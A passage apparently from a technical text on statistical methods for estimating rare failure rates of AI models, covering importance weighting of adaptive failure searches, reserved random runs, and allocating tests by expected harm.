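If the search chooses inputs at random with known probabilities, the evaluator can weight each result by the input's share of real traffic divided by its probability of selection, as in Hait's unbiased estimate. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) applies this to tests of whether a simplified neural network behaves like the original. A fraction α of the tests comes from a search for disagreements and the rest from the target distribution, so no weight can exceed 1/(1 − α). As with Hait's estimate, the search can change after every result without causing bias.

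The mixture can make it harder to show that failures are rare. In one experiment with α = 0.3, Asiaee needed 131 tests to certify that the two networks agreed at least 90% of the time, but only 64 with ordinary random sampling. The search was more useful for finding disagreements.

The same can happen in the running example. If half of the runs follow real traffic and half go to hazardous requests, the test finds about 251 failures, but the estimate of P has a relative error of 93%. That error is larger than under proportional allocation, because only about 495 runs go to sensitive advice, where most failures occur. If the first half follows Neyman's rule instead, the relative error falls to 54% and the test finds about 261 failures. The largest weight rises from 2 to 3.9, which is still moderate.

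*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* searches for a language model's failures and estimates their rate. It uses templates for school math problems, each with about 100,000 versions that differ in their names and numbers. Over ten rounds, the search becomes more likely to sample the values that appear in failed problems. This works because failures often share a cause. On one template, about 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures involved the fraction 2/7.

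For the final estimate, the original mix of problems makes up 10% to 50% of the sampling distribution. The evaluator can also reuse runs from the search if it weights each one by the probabilities the search was using when it drew that run. To reach the same interval width, uniform sampling needed 1 to 17 times as many runs as the method in most tests, and 156 times as many in the method's best test. The method saved almost no runs when failures were spread over many values, as on a template where Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite failed 2.6% of the time.

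These savings may be hard to match in practice. The paper reports the best combinations of search size and sample size after trying many, but an evaluator has to choose them in advance. The paper also counted a failure only when most of several answers were wrong. This rule excludes occasional errors, such as a harmful answer that appears once in thousands of runs, and leaves the consistent ones that a search can learn to find.

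Reweighting cannot account for a type of failure that never appeared in the search. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* therefore calculates two estimates from the same batch of outputs, with the extrapolated rate as its main result and the reweighted rate as a check. A large gap between them is a sign that at least one is wrong.

### Reserving runs for the estimate

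Often nobody knows the selection probabilities, for example when people invent the test prompts. In that case, the evaluator can reserve part of the budget for random samples from each stratum and use only those samples to estimate P.

This reduces precision only slightly in the running example. If the evaluator reserves 5,000 runs and divides them by Neyman's rule, the relative error is 55%, compared with 54% when half the budget went to random hazardous requests and all the runs counted towards the estimate. The search runs add little precision because hazardous requests account for only 3.5% of the variance under Neyman allocation. Reserving 2,000 runs instead would raise the relative error to 88%.

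In return, the search can follow any lead. It can reword a prompt that nearly failed, repeat it hundreds of times or drop a whole topic. Its results can also guide how to split the reserved runs across categories, as a pilot would.

If the developer plans to fix the failures, the search should come first. The reserved runs can then test the repaired system, which is the one that people will use.

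### Allocation by expected harm

When some failures do more harm than others, the evaluator may want to estimate the expected harm per request instead of P. Let L_h be the harm from a random run in stratum h, with zero for a pass. The expected harm is Σ w_h E[L_h], and its weighted estimate has variance

Σ w_h² s_h²/n_h

where s_h is the standard deviation of L_h. This is the variance formula for P with s_h in place of σ_h, so the best split is proportional to w_h s_h. If every failure in stratum h does the same harm c_h, and failures are rare, the number of runs is proportional to

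w_h c_h √p_h

A stratum whose failures are four times as harmful therefore needs four times as many runs per unit of traffic, while one whose failures are four times as frequent needs only twice as many.

Suppose again that a hazardous failure in the running example does 50 times as much harm as any other. The best split is then 1,687 runs for everyday requests, 1,854 for sensitive advice and 6,459 for hazardous requests.

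| Split of 10,000 runs | Hazardous runs | Relative error of expected harm | Relative error of P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for P | 352 | 22% | 39% |
| Best for expected harm | 6,459 | 6.5% | 64% |

Expected harm is easier to estimate than P here because hazardous requests cause 96% of the harm and fail often enough to measure. Since the best split for estimating harm relies on known failure rates, it has far more hazardous runs than the 477 that give the lowest bound on harm when a test finds no failures.

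Harm usually varies from one failure to the next, which increases s_h. If the average harm of a failure is c_h and its standard deviation is v_h c_h, then s_h is approximately c_h √(p_h(1 + v_h²)). Suppose one hazardous failure in ten does 500 units of harm and the others do none. The average harm is still 50 units, but v_h is 3, and the best share of samples for hazardous requests rises from 65% to 86%.

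*Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) describes a similar result for choosing individual inputs. When the outcome is partly random, the best selection probabilities depend on the average squared outcome for each input. An input that rarely fails can therefore need many runs if its failures are very harmful.

A wrong guess about a failure rate only makes the estimate less precise, but a wrong harm value changes the quantity being estimated. On the airline study's scale, a failure involving an irreversible action counts as five times as bad as a failed lookup. If it is really 100 times as bad, the total impact greatly understates the worst failures. An evaluator can use rough harm values to divide samples among categories, then assess each observed failure individually for the estimate. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury warn that poor impact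 scores could leave serious scenarios undertested, and that finding no failures in a few trials does not show that a scenario is safe.
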